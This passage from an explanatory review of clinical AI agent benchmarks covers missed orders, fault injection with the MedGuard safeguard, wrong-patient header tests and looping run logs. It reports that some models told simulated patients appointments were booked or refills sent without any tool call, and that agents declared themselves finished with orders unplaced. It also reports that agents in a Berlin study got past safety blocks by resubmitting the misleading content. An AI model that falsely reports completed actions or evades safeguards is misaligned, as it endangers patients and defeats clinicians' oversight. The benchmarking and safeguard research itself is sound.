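The all-or-nothing rule makes these scores lower than the agents' success rates on individual checkpoints. An agent that passed each checkpoint 89% of the time, independently of the others, would complete about 46% of tasks, since 0.89^6.7 ≈ 0.46.

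The last column shows how the failures are spread across tasks. If GPT-5.5 had the same 46.3% chance of success on every task, it would succeed three times in a row on only about 10% of them (0.463³ ≈ 0.10). It did so on 28%, so it handles some tasks dependably. It never completed about 43% of the tasks, and its results on the remaining 29% or so changed from run to run, which means a hospital would learn very little from trying the agent once on one of those.

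#### Where the agents fail

On average across the 12 models, half of the failed checkpoints involved clinical reasoning, 19% actions, 18% documentation and 12% finding data. Liu and colleagues looked more closely at GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Both models left out something the rubric required, such as a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning, far more often than they reached an outright wrong conclusion, which was rare.

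The output gap, in which an order exists only in the note, was the most common type of failed action for these two models. In the potassium task, a repeat test that the agent mentioned only in its plan would never reach the laboratory, because the laboratory works from orders.

Failed actions made up between 14% and 21% of failures in every model, strong or weak. Liu and colleagues infer that the difficulty of turning a decision into an order is largely independent of a model's ability. The data don't fully support this inference, because failed actions can stay a constant share of all failures while their number falls. GPT-5.5, for example, had fewer failures than Claude Opus 4.6 in every category, including actions.

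Comparing the final note with the record would catch an output gap, but it wouldn't catch a mistake in the plan itself. In the run with the missing cardiology referral, the patient had secondary adrenal insufficiency, meaning the pituitary gland wasn't signaling the adrenal glands properly. The agent concluded that the adrenal glands themselves had failed and recommended fludrocortisone, a hormone that the patient didn't need and that can cause high blood pressure and low potassium. The comparison would have caught the missing referral but not the unneeded fludrocortisone.

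Reading more of the record seems to help. GPT-5.5 averaged 42 tool calls per task, while Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 25 and sometimes contradicted the chart. It said one patient was not taking an acid-suppressing drug when the record listed pantoprazole. Thoroughness alone isn't enough, since Kimi-K2.6 also averaged 42 calls but completed only 17% of tasks.

#### Newer models

GPT-5.5 still led Liu and colleagues' leaderboard in June 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, so the best current agent probably does better than 46%.

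Other simulations suggest that diagnosis is improving faster than the rest of agents' clinical work. In *Diagnosing Before the Answer* (2026), a test built on real emergency visits for chest pain, newer models could exceed physicians' diagnostic accuracy, but agents still repeated actions, disobeyed instructions and missed critical information. *ClinEnv* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) had seven models manage real hospital admissions stage by stage. It scored their decisions with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missing and unnecessary decisions. The best model scored only 0.31 overall. Models identified discharge diagnoses, with a score of 0.51, far more reliably than treatments and procedures.

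### The same task, five times

Bellibatlu and colleagues ran 50 MedAgentBench tasks five times each with identical inputs and compared the orders across runs. They chose tasks of the kinds that can involve writing to the record. PhysicianBench also repeats each task, but compares only whether the agent succeeded.

The experiments used two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, with roughly four and eight billion parameters, compressed to run on a single consumer graphics card. A hospital that can't send records to an outside company might choose models of this size, but they are much weaker than the ones in the table above. Each model ran at two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses each word, for a total of 1,000 runs.

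The rates cover only tasks on which the agent placed an order in at least one of the five runs, since orders can't differ on a task where the agent never places any.

| What differed between the five runs | Qwen, temperature 0.05 | Qwen, 0.7 | Llama, 0.05 | Llama, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The set of orders, in any respect | 3 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 11 of 21 | 43 of 43 |
| Whether the agent sent any order | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 1 of 21 | 26 of 43 |
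| The server address | 3 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 8 of 21 | 12 of 43 |
| The clinical content, such as the test, drug, dose or recorded value | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 21 | 28 of 43 |
| The benchmark's pass or fail verdict | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 8 of 21 | 21 of 43 |

The 43 of 43 figure needs the most careful reading because it counts a task if even one run differed from the others in any way, so it can only rise as the number of runs grows. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore also calculated how often two runs of the same task disagreed. For Llama, 78% of pairs disagreed at the higher temperature and 33% at the lower one. For Qwen, 29% and 8% did.

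In 26 of the 43 tasks, Llama sent an order on some runs and none on others. Some of these tasks call for an order only if a laboratory value is low or out of date, and the count doesn't separate orders wrongly left out from orders wrongly placed. Across those 26 tasks, 72 runs ended without an order, and the agent declared itself finished in 61 of them. A clinician who saw only the agent's closing message could not have told these 61 runs from complete ones.

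The differences in content are harder to explain as clumsy formatting. The runs used different clinical codes in 23 tasks, recorded different values in 18, named different drugs in 5 and gave different doses in 3, with some overlap. All the runs used the same model at the same setting.

The pass or fail score often hid the variation. On 22 of Llama's 43 tasks, the orders differed across the five runs but the score was the same each time, almost always a fail. No task that an agent passed every time had clinically different orders. The study therefore shows that weak agents fail in a new way on each attempt, but not whether strong agents also vary their orders on tasks they usually get right.

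Setting the temperature to zero may not keep a model's output from varying on a busy server. It made the output exactly repeatable on a computer that handled one request at a time, but when Bellibatlu and colleagues sent other requests to the same computer, 4 of 12 test set-ups began to give varying text. They saw this in short answers rather than orders, but a hospital server with many users would always be handling other requests.

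A hospital could use this method as a check by running the agent twice and comparing the two sets of orders before sending either. A mismatch would reveal a problem even if no one knew the right answer. This roughly doubles the cost of running the agent, and an agent that makes the same mistake both times will pass.

### Claims of actions that never happened

*PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as assistants for patients rather than doctors, using the same 1,200 scenarios for each. A second LLM plays the patient, and the agent has 15 tools for tasks such as booking appointments, requesting refills and messaging a doctor. The simulated clinic saves each change. Two LLMs then score the conversation using the log of tool calls, so they can check whether a booking took place.

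Qwen3-Next-80B frequently told patients that it had booked an appointment or submitted a refill without calling any tool. Qwen3-235B did this too. The four strongest models, two from Anthropic and two from OpenAI, never said a task was done without making the corresponding tool call. GPT-OSS-120B also scored poorly overall, but it rarely claimed to have done something it hadn't and usually offered a workaround, so general weakness doesn't fully explain the difference. Qwen3-Next-80B carried out tasks correctly in 58% of conversations, compared with 97% or 98% for the top four, though this measure also counts other mistakes.

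The stronger models' remaining errors came more from skipping confirmations and not checking tool replies. Some agents built on Claude models repeatedly told a patient that an appointment was on July 2 when the tool had booked July 3. A check that looks only for a matching tool call would miss this error, so the software must also compare the details in the agent's message with the saved entry.

These results seem to conflict with PhysicianBench, where two leading models left orders unplaced. Task length probably explains much of the difference. A conversation in PatientAgentBench averaged 6.5 turns and usually centred on one request, while a PhysicianBench task can involve several orders and dozens of tool calls. Wording also matters, because a plan that recommends a referral isn't quite a claim to have made one, although the patient doesn't get an appointment in either case.

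The two judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also ranked first and second as agents, which is a reason for caution about the ranking. Licensed clinicians rescored 75 of the conversations. On task execution, their average score was within one point of the judges' score on a five-point scale in 84% of cases, and the judges were stricter on average.

### Answers that go beyond the evidence

An agent can also state a conclusion when the record lacks the evidence for it. In the potassium task, it might write that the replacement worked when nobody has taken the repeat sample.

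*CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents with 25 audit questions, each applied to 30 real patients from one American medical centre. One question is whether a patient developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent searches the record without changing it and answers yes, no, "lack of data" or "medically ambiguous".

The best of 16 systems, GPT-5.5, gave the right answer in 76.1% of cases. The study's over-commitment rate is the share of unanswerable cases in which a system nevertheless says yes or no:

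*over-commitment = yes or no answers to unanswerable cases ÷ all unanswerable cases*

When the record did not contain the answer, the systems over-committed by answering anyway in 21.3% to 55.3% of cases. The rate was 38.7% for GPT-5.5 and 32.0% for Claude Opus 5. Every system made the opposite error, declining to answer when the record did contain the answer, less often, at rates from 7.3% to 16.5%.

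In one case, the systems had to judge whether the record established what had triggered confusion in a patient with cirrhosis. Infection of the fluid in the patient's abdomen was a dangerous possible trigger, but nobody had taken a sample, so the correct answer was "lack of data". Thirteen of the 16 systems answered yes or no, with stated confidence of 78% to 100%, and seven of those ruled out the infection. GPT-5.6 Sol noted the missing test but still answered no.

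A rule check could stop the worst of these statements by requiring a result from the relevant test before an agent can record a condition as excluded. Someone would have to write a rule for each condition, much as the project's clinicians listed forbidden shortcuts for every question, such as treating the time of an order as the time of the procedure. When Chatrath and colleagues stopped crediting right answers reached through a forbidden shortcut, the systems' scores fell by 4.8 to 14.8 percentage points.

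Comparing two runs of the same agent would miss many of these errors. In a shorter account for the company Scale AI, also titled *CliniCARE-Bench*, Chatrath, Zhu and Xue (2026) report that the systems mostly repeated their own wrong answers over three attempts. The comparison should still work well against the erratic ordering of small models.

The reference answers contain some errors. They come from a vote among three models, two of which (GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) were also among the 16 systems tested. Clinicians who reviewed a sample agreed with the vote in 64 of 70 cases. Where the models had split two to one, the clinicians agreed with the majority in only 18 of 24.

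### From simulated records to live hospitals

These percentages don't measure how often agents would make errors in a hospital. The benchmarks use cases chosen to be difficult or informative. Two thirds of the PatientAgentBench scenarios involve several illnesses or many drugs, and CliniCARE-Bench deliberately includes many cases without a clear answer. A failed task isn't necessarily harmful either, since an agent can fail a PhysicianBench task by leaving one item out of an otherwise sound plan. No clinician reviews the orders in these tests, whereas one would if the agent could only draft them.

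Simulated records also rule out some failures. PhysicianBench loads only the relevant patient's record onto each server, so an agent has almost no chance to place an order for the wrong patient. Nobody else works in the record during a run, so no colleague gives potassium and no new lab result arrives between the agent's search and its order. MedAgentBench does test whether an agent notices that a value is old, with tasks that call for a new HbA1c test if the last is more than a year old, but benchmarks don't test whether an agent notices that a value has changed since its search.

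The benchmark servers also allow agents to do more than many real ones would. PhysicianBench lets an agent create drug orders, test orders and referrals. On systems like Apotti's or Oracle's newer platform, a person would have to place some or all of these.

Benchmarks provide good evidence that agents leave out orders, misstate bookings and overstate the evidence even when every tool works. Better networks and servers won't remove those failures, so a hospital needs checks on the agent's output as well as on its connections. Benchmarks are also a fair way to compare models, or to compare one agent with and without a safeguard, because the tasks are the same each time. They provide little evidence about lost replies and half-saved changes unless researchers add such faults, as Zhan and colleagues did with MedAgentBench tasks.

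## Experiments that break the tools on purpose

In fault injection, researchers deliberately cause a failure and observe what the system does next. To test an agent, they usually place a small program called a proxy between the agent and the record server. The proxy passes most requests through unchanged, but at a chosen moment it returns an error, a timeout or another patient's result. When the reply to an order gets lost in a working hospital, nobody can be sure whether the server saved the order. In the experiment, researchers know because they control whether the proxy forwards it. They can also run the same task with and without the fault. If the agent fails only with the fault, the fault is probably the cause.

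If every tool call has the same chance of a fault, longer tasks tend to have more faults, so a low score may mean only that the tasks were long. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026), a test outside medicine, gives each eligible tool call the same chance of a fault, up to 50%. With a 10% chance per call, the chance of at least one fault is 27% for a task of three calls and 94% for a task of 27 calls, the average in PhysicianBench. MedToolFault, the benchmark that Zhan and colleagues released in November 2026, avoids this problem in its main experiment by assigning a single fault to each run.

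### Six ways to break a record server

MedToolFault uses 300 MedAgentBench tasks, but its server saves the agent's writes. Zhan and colleagues set aside 45 tasks to develop their safeguard, MedGuard, and tested on the other 255, which involve different patients. Sixty of the test tasks require a write.

Not every fault suits every task, since a timed-out write can't occur in a task that only reads. Matching faults to tasks gave 806 faulted runs for each model and each way of handling faults:

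| Fault | Runs | What the proxy does | How MedGuard responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface drift | 152 | Rejects searches by "patient", although the server's public description lists "subject" | Looks up the accepted term and rewrites the request |
| Transient error | 255 | Returns a "service unavailable" error | Repeats a failed read a limited number of times |
| Stale or incomplete data | 71 | Supplies an old result | Fetches the results again from the authoritative source and follows every page |
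| Patient mismatch | 104 | Supplies another patient's results | Compares the patient references and reads the right record |
| Conflicting sources | 104 | Supplies a preliminary result that contradicts the record | Keeps only final, amended or corrected results |
| Ambiguous write | 120 | Reports a timeout, having saved the write in 60 runs and not in the other 60 | Compares the record before and after the write |

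A run counts as a success only if it meets three conditions at once:

*safe success = right answer + required change made + no forbidden change*

Forbidden changes include duplicates, unnecessary orders, orders with the wrong content and orders for the wrong patient. Zhan and colleagues count runs with a forbidden change separately, as "unsafe states". An agent that never places a required order fails without creating an unsafe state.

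The experiment covered eight open models, none larger than 14 billion parameters. Qwen3-8B ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning, for a total of nine configurations. Without a safeguard, the agents failed in 32.2% to 67.8% of faulted runs on tasks that the same configuration had solved without faults. These figures include runs in which the agent never reached the broken call, so the failure rate when the agent did reach it was probably higher.

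### How MedGuard handles a timed-out write

Suppose a patient has a 40 mEq potassium order from last week, and the agent is about to place the same order today. Before sending it, MedGuard searches for equivalent orders and records the ID of last week's. The new order then times out, and MedGuard repeats the search.

If MedGuard finds exactly one ID that wasn't in its search before the write, it treats today's order as saved and doesn't send it again. If it finds only last week's ID, it sends the order once more. If it finds two or more new IDs, or the search fails, it leaves the outcome unresolved. Without that earlier search, MedGuard could mistake last week's order for today's, and the patient would go without potassium.

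Like any read-back, the method needs only search from the server, but it assumes that a saved order appears in searches immediately and that nobody else is placing the same order at the same time.

### How much the safeguard helped

MedGuard improved safe success in all nine configurations, by 13.7 to 46.6 percentage points on the tasks each could solve without faults.

| Configuration | Success without faults or MedGuard | With faults, no MedGuard | With faults and MedGuard | Gain on solvable tasks |
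|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 87.8% | 44.8% | 88.6% | 46.6 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 73.3% | 51.2% | 75.9% | 20.4 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 70.2% | 47.5% | 75.6% | 21.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 59.2% | 37.5% | 46.0% | 15.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 52.9% | 22.8% | 43.4% | 44.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.1% | 29.5% | 52.6% | 41.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 40.0% | 25.3% | 32.6% | 13.7 |
| Phi-4-mini | 23.5% | 6.7% | 14.1% | 32.5 |
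| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.3% | 7.6% | 13.5% | 20.2 |

The last column leaves out tasks the model couldn't do anyway and gives each remaining task equal weight, so it doesn't equal the difference between the two columns before it. For the weakest models, it is based on few tasks; Llama solved only 34 of the 255. For Qwen2.5-14B, the gain across all 255 tasks was small enough to be due to chance.

Agents that were good at the tasks were still vulnerable to faults. Reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's success rate from 53% to 88% when there were no faults, but faults still cut that rate roughly in half. With MedGuard, the same model did about as well under faults as it had without them.

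A cheaper approach would be to tell the agent what to do when a tool fails. Zhan and colleagues tried this by giving agents a checklist for verifying identity, evidence and the outcome of writes. In another version, the software attached the relevant evidence from the record but left the decision to the agent. These tests included a somewhat larger model, GPT-OSS-20B:

| Safe success with faults | No help | Checklist | Evidence attached | MedGuard |
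|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 53.8% | 51.2% | 56.7% | 71.8% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 49.0% | 59.9% | 57.6% | 79.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 70.0% | 69.4% | 71.0% | 92.2% |

The checklist helped only Ministral, and attaching the evidence added little for the other two. These models had access to the same interfaces as MedGuard and could have made the same searches, but they did much better when software made the searches and acted on the results. Llama, the fourth model in this test, did not do clearly better with MedGuard than with the checklist.

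Most of the benefit came from two parts of MedGuard. Removing its checks on reads lowered success by 7 to 16 points in the three models above, and removing its before-and-after comparison lowered it by 5 to 7. Removing automatic retries and request repair made no clear difference. When Zhan and colleagues capped every run at 12 tool calls, including MedGuard's own, the three models still gained 14 to 21 points, so extra calls don't fully explain the gains.

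The benefit for transient errors is less certain. MedGuard makes some calls before the agent's request, and in the standard test one of these could trigger the single planned error, so the agent's request went through without an error. When the researchers aimed the error at the agent's own request, GPT-OSS-20B did 2.75 points worse with MedGuard than without it.

MedGuard also did less well on unfamiliar material. On 100 questions from a separate collection of hospital records, each asked once under each of five faults, GPT-OSS-20B answered 133 of 500 correctly without help, 175 with the checklist and 187 with MedGuard. The small difference between the checklist and MedGuard could be due to chance, and Ministral and Llama did not clearly do better with help than without it.

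### The duplicate test

The 60 runs in which the server saved the order before the timeout directly test blind retries. Qwen3-8B with reasoning created 51 duplicate orders when a program repeated its failed requests, 5 with no safeguard, and none with MedGuard. An ordinary retry function, which many programmers would add routinely, was therefore far more dangerous than no safeguard.

No configuration created a duplicate in these runs with MedGuard. This is weaker evidence that MedGuard helped Llama and Phi, which created no duplicates without it either. Both performed poorly overall, and an agent that rarely places an order has few chances to duplicate one.

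The principle also holds outside medicine. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) tested software that checks the system's state before allowing a retry. The software significantly reduced duplicates in every tested setting and kept task success high.

### Saved orders that searches miss

MedGuard failed when Zhan and colleagues hid a newly saved order from the next search, as can happen when a server takes time to update its index. All four models they tested, including GPT-OSS-20B, succeeded in 0 of 60 runs. MedGuard's rule treats an order missing from the search as unsaved, so it sent the order again.

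*RetryBench* (2026) lists this delay in visibility, along with a slow server, among the reasons an empty search doesn't prove that a write failed. Waiting can help if the length of the delay is known. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026), one simulated website takes up to three minutes to show a new post. The researchers instructed some agents to wait out such documented delays before concluding that something doesn't exist, and to escalate to a person if they still couldn't confirm it.

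Before connecting an agent, a hospital can save test orders and time how long they take to appear in searches. If an order can take 20 seconds to appear, a safeguard that searches after two seconds will create duplicates. Even a long wait won't be enough on a day when the server is unusually slow.

### A second person in the same record

MedGuard's other assumption also fails in ordinary hospital work, because doctors, nurses and pharmacists use the same record at the same time. Zhan and colleagues simulated this by having another program place an equivalent order. GPT-OSS-20B succeeded in 3 of 120 runs without MedGuard and 60 of 120 with it. Even with MedGuard, 58 runs ended in an unsafe state, though the other program's order contributed to some of these.

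Suppose a doctor orders 40 mEq of potassium between MedGuard's two searches. If the server never saved the agent's order, MedGuard attributes the doctor's order to the agent, though the patient still gets the right dose. If the server saved both orders, MedGuard finds two new ones and can't identify which is the agent's. Giving the agent's order its own identifier distinguishes the two but doesn't remove the extra 40 mEq. Someone still has to decide which order to cancel, so the software should alert the doctor to both.

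### Higher success with more unsafe changes

A safeguard can raise the success rate and the number of harmful changes at the same time. Zhan and colleagues counted unsafe states in the 202 faulted runs per configuration that required a write:

| Model | Unsafe states without MedGuard | With MedGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 67 | 5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 36 | 13 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 73 | 48 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 125 | 174 |
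| Phi-4-mini | 22 | 71 |

The count also rose for Qwen2.5-14B and for Qwen3-8B with reasoning, which had the largest gain in success. One plausible reason is that an agent whose searches work gets further through its task and has more chances to write something wrong. MedGuard checks the evidence an agent reads and whether a write was saved, but not whether the order was a good idea.

A hospital that tests an agent only on its overall success rate could approve a change that makes the agent's orders worse. In a later experiment, Zhan and colleagues changed the laboratory values and dates so that the right decision differed from task to task. With MedGuard, Ministral's success under faults rose by 23 points, but its unsafe states in runs that required a write also rose, from 172 to 307 out of 504. The improvement didn't come from carrying out required orders more reliably.

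### A useful error message that disappeared

On a set of tasks built from outside data, MedGuard reduced Qwen3.5-9B's unsafe states from 12 to 0 out of 435, but the model's successes under faults also fell, from 481 to 297 out of 732. Even without faults, its successes fell from 125 to 69 out of 138.

Zhan and colleagues traced the loss to MedGuard's error messages. When the model made a mistake in a search, the server returned a detailed explanation of the error, but MedGuard replaced it with a general notice that verification had failed. The model then repeated the invalid search and never placed the order, which is partly why its unsafe states fell to zero. All 290 newly failed runs fit this pattern, though the researchers looked for it only after seeing the results. GPT-OSS-20B, with the same safeguard and tasks, improved from 519 successes to 726.

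The obvious fix is to give the agent the server's original message along with the warning that the data are unverified. Nobody has tested this yet, but it seems unlikely to do harm.

### What these results leave open

All the models in these experiments are small, with at most 20 billion parameters, and the strongest current models may recover from faults much better without help. The tasks come from only ten templates, and the later ones follow rules that the researchers wrote and clinicians haven't validated as treatment advice. The researchers also chose the proportions of faults, so a 50% failure rate in these experiments doesn't predict the failure rate in a hospital.

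The proxy always left one authoritative source intact, so MedGuard could replace a stale value by reading again. A hospital might not be able to guarantee this. If a laboratory update is stuck in a queue, for example, a second read of the EHR returns the same old number. The 71 stale-data runs test whether software can choose the better of two sources, but they don't cover cases where both are out of date.

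### Tampered patient headers

Hospitals had wrong-patient errors long before they had agents. *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* describes how someone mistook the record of a newborn, "MC Jane Doe" (male child of Jane Doe), for his mother's and ordered psychotropic drugs for him. In another case, surgeons removed a healthy kidney from a man who had the same name as the intended patient.

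*Clinical Agents Don’t Care* (Klang et al., 2025) tested whether agents notice that a document belongs to someone else. It used real emergency department data from MIMIC-IV, a public research database. The agents had to copy diagnosis codes from the headers of hospital visits into a patient's record. Each agent received ten visits by the same patient and could enter "UNKNOWN" or leave an entry out if it was unsure.

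The researchers then tampered with one of the ten visits. In one version they replaced the whole header with another patient's. In the others they changed one digit of the medical record number (MRN), which a hospital uses to identify a patient, or shifted the patient's age. Six models made 1.2 million tool calls in total.

GPT-4.1 marked the swapped header as unknown in 17.4% of runs and never flagged the smaller changes to the number or age. GPT-4.1-nano flagged 4.4% of the swaps and under 1% of the smaller changes. GPT-5-chat never identified a mismatch, though it gave no response in 12.6% of cases. The other models also rarely withheld an answer.

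The agents had nine untouched visits for comparison and an easy way to signal doubt, although their job was to copy codes, and a hurried clerk with the same instruction might also have copied all ten. The codes they copied were mostly correct for the visit, but the visit was another patient's. Klang and colleagues therefore see misbinding, the attachment of data to the wrong patient, as the main danger, rather than miscoding. A later check of the codes alone would find nothing wrong.

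### What newer models do

No one seems to have published the same test on the models of 2026. The closest evidence concerns other kinds of mismatch. In *EHR-RobustGym*, Qiao, Jin and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of questions about MIMIC-IV records. The record supports one question in each pair, while the other contains a condition that the record doesn't meet. For instance, a question asks for the first insulin dose after a patient's potassium rose above 6.0 mmol/L. The patient received 10 units at 09:00, but the high potassium result came at 10:00 and no insulin followed it. The agent should answer that there was no such dose. If it reports the 09:00 dose, it has overlooked the order of events.

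| Model | Success on supported questions | On unsupported questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.4% | 58.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.3% | 55.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.5% | 26.3% |
| Average of seven large models | 62.2% | 37.9% |

The scoring also requires an agent to show evidence for declining to answer, so some of the failures may be correct refusals with poor support. These models do far better than GPT-4.1 did with tampered headers, but they still miss many mismatches. Instructions to check the evidence again raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score on the unsupported questions by 6.1 points but left GPT-5.4 slightly worse.

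Other tests of newer models don't isolate wrong-patient errors. In PatientAgentBench, Vatanparvar and colleagues gave the lowest score to actions for the wrong patient, but also to actions that involved the wrong medication or lacked the patient's confirmation, so the scores don't show how often an agent picked the wrong patient. The Berlin radiology study by Eminovic and colleagues used models from late 2026, but every set-up, even the one with the fewest safeguards, included an automatic check for patient consistency, so the results can't show how the agents would have done without it.

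### An identity check that doesn't depend on the model

A program can find every kind of tampering that Klang and colleagues tried, because it only has to compare a few fields. To a program, a one-digit change is as obvious as a complete swap. *Large Language Models in Clinical Neurology*, a 2026 review, likewise recommends fixed checks on patient identifiers before an agent acts. In the potassium task, such a check would work like this:

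1. When the clinician starts the agent, the software takes the patient's record number from the open chart and stores it outside the model. It also reads the patient's name and date of birth.
2. After each search, the software compares the patient reference on every returned item with the stored number. It removes items that belong to someone else before the model sees them.
3. If a document has its own header, the software compares the record number and date of birth there with the stored ones. If the header gives only an age, the software calculates the expected age on the date of the visit.
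4. Before each write, the software confirms that the order names the stored patient, and that every result behind the order has passed the earlier comparisons.

The record number and date of birth should count the most. Two patients can share a name, as in the kidney case, so a matching surname isn't enough reason to proceed. One patient can also appear under two names after a marriage, so a different surname alone is a reason to ask.

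In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri put errors into agent runs that had been completed correctly. In 60 of them, Ghafouri replaced the patient's number in a search or an order with another real patient's. A rule-based checker caught all 60. Six LLM checkers, which read the whole run, caught 98% on average, so a language model can find a wrong patient when it is only checking for errors.

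The checker needs to see the agent's searches and orders as well as its final answer. In half of the 60 cases, the final answer was the same as in the correct run, so no checker could have found the error from the answer alone. When the LLM checkers saw only the task and final answer, they also raised false alarms on 56% of correct runs. The rate fell to about 7% when they were also given the tool calls and the server's replies.

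The comparison works only once the software knows which patient is meant. If a clinician asks for potassium for "Mrs Smith" and the search returns three patients, the software has no stored number to compare. When a search returns several matches, a rule from Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, blocks everything except another patient search until exactly one patient remains. Their other rules forbid writes without a patient reference, limit each session to one patient, and require the agent to retrieve the patient before writing to the record.

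Mondl and colleagues, who work for a company that sells agent controls, replayed recorded MedAgentBench runs through their full set of rules. The rule against writes without a patient reference fired 4 times, and the one-patient rule fired 50 times. A rule requiring the agent to restate the patient's identity and get the user's confirmation before every write fired 416 times. Among the runs with the benchmark's original tools, 89 attempted a write, and the rules together blocked all of them. MedAgentBench has no clinician to confirm a write, so the confirmation rule would block correct and incorrect orders alike. In a hospital, it would interrupt a clinician for each order. Asking only when the identifiers disagree would cause far fewer interruptions.

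### Withhold the write and ask

The right response to a mismatch depends on where the wrong data came from. In MedToolFault, the record was correct but the reply contained another patient's results, so MedGuard could solve the problem by reading again. In the experiment by Klang and colleagues, the visit itself had the wrong header, so a second read would return it again. The software should therefore read once more and, if the mismatch remains, withhold the write and ask a person.

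The agent should hold back only the data the mismatch affects. If one visit in ten has the wrong record number, the agent can store the codes from the other nine. When it asks the clinician about the mismatch, it should show both values side by side, such as a record number ending in 4471 on the visit and 4417 in the chart. The agent shouldn't correct the number itself, however likely a typing error looks, because 4471 may belong to a real patient whose chart is missing a visit.

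An agent that leaves the entry out should also tell someone. When GPT-5-chat omitted a response, it avoided a possible error in the record, but nobody learned that a visit might belong to someone else. In the potassium task, a silent omission could leave a patient untreated, so the request for help also needs a deadline and a named person to receive it.

The check can't help if the clinician had the wrong chart open at the start. In one case in the patient identification guidance, staff let a patient in cardiac arrest die because they had opened another patient's record, which contained a do-not-resuscitate order. Every comparison above would have passed, because all the data in that record belonged to the same wrong person. The agent should therefore display the patient's name and date of birth once before it begins, so the clinician can notice if the wrong chart is open.

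## Run logs: repeated actions and false claims of completion

A run log records, in order, every tool call an agent made, every reply it got and every message the model produced. It can show problems that don't appear in a final score. In one clinical test, an agent made 40 tool calls, and the last 31 achieved nothing.

Ding, Jiang and colleagues built this test, WARD, from real hospital admissions (*Seeing Is Not Acting*, 2026). The agent requests records, tests, procedures and treatments one at a time, and the software replies with what happened in the real admission. If a request depends on a step the agent hasn't taken yet, the software reports that a step is missing but doesn't name it. Four models each attempted ten cases, with a limit of 40 actions in all but one case. Only one of the 40 runs reached the end. Malformed tool calls or lost connections cut 13 runs short, and the other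 26 ran out of actions.

### How loops arise

GPT-5.6 Sol produced the run with 31 wasted actions. The patient was a 69-year-old woman with a breast mass. The agent requested a biopsy too early, but then found the missing consent records and ultrasound, completed the biopsy and read the result, which showed an invasive carcinoma. Next it ordered tests for tumour markers. The software replied that the request was valid but had no recorded outcome to release. This reply didn't make clear whether the order had gone through, was still waiting or would never produce a result. The agent sent an identical order, although its instructions prohibited this. By call 26 it was requesting the surgeon's record of an operation that nobody had performed.

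The unproductive actions are partly due to the simulation, which can only replay what happened to the real patient. Ding and colleagues reviewed five failed runs and judged 24 of 168 unproductive actions to be clinically reasonable.

An empty reply can mislead an agent as much as an unclear error. In one of the PhysicianBench logs that Liu and colleagues published, Claude Opus 4.6 searched a patient's diagnoses for the code E03 and found nothing. The full list, which the agent had already read, included hypothyroidism under E03.9, so the search apparently needed the complete code. The agent had just tried three other shortened codes with the same result, and none of the replies included a reason. It moved on, but another agent might have kept trying codes until something stopped it.

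Agents also get stuck on pending steps. In WARD, 28% of actions ran into a missing prerequisite. Models later cleared between 6% (Gemini 3.6 Flash) and 67% (GPT-5.6 Sol) of these obstacles. Sometimes an agent waits for something it already has. In a part of WARD without tools, Qwen3-14B correctly restated two cell reports on a thyroid patient, then listed both as results it was still waiting for. An agent with tools that made this mistake could search for the reports indefinitely, because no reply would match what it expected.

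A safeguard can also cause a loop. In the radiology study by Eminovic and colleagues at the Charité hospital in Berlin, MiniMax M3 tried to save a summary about a patient with a collapsed lung, and the safeguards wrongly blocked it four times. The agent then asked for clarification and finished, but the summary never reached the record. The study allowed only two revisions per blocked action, so the agent had presumably started a fresh attempt, which resets such a count. A hospital's software should count blocks per document or order and keep that count when the agent starts over.

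In the same study, agents sometimes got past a block by removing only the statement that a rule had rejected and resubmitting the rest, including the misleading content. Such a run doesn't look like a loop in the log, because the second attempt succeeds.

### What a loop costs

The model receives the whole history again at every step, so late steps cost more than early ones. Models process text in tokens, which are pieces of words. If the starting prompt has *P* tokens and each step adds *d*, the first step processes *P* tokens, the second *P + d*, and so on. Over *n* steps, the total is:

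*input tokens = nP + d · n(n − 1)/2*

If an agent's prompt starts at 4,000 tokens and grows by 1,500 with each step, a 20-step run processes 80,000 + 285,000 = 365,000 tokens. A 100-step run has five times as many steps but processes about 21 times as many tokens (400,000 + 7,425,000, or about 7.8 million).

Many providers store the unchanged part of the prompt and charge less for it. If stored tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, a 20-step run costs as much as 66,000 full-price tokens and a 100-step run as much as 920,000, so the longer run still costs 14 times as much. *TurnCost* (2026), a study of coding agents, found that ignoring such discounts overstates a run's cost about sevenfold when storage works almost perfectly. It also found that the number of turns explained 84% of the variation in the logarithm of a run's cost, while the size of the tool replies explained only 4%. Removing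 useless steps should therefore save much more than shortening tool replies.

The delay caused by a loop matters more to a patient than the bill. The slowest agent in the Charité study, a Qwen model on the hospital's own server, took 348 seconds for an average of 11.4 tool calls, or about 30 seconds per call. At that speed, a loop of 100 calls would take about 50 minutes. During that time, a patient with a potassium of 3.1 may go untreated because the staff believe the agent is dealing with it. The server also handled only one request at a time, so in a similar set-up one looping agent would slow down all the others.

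### Testing the stop rules

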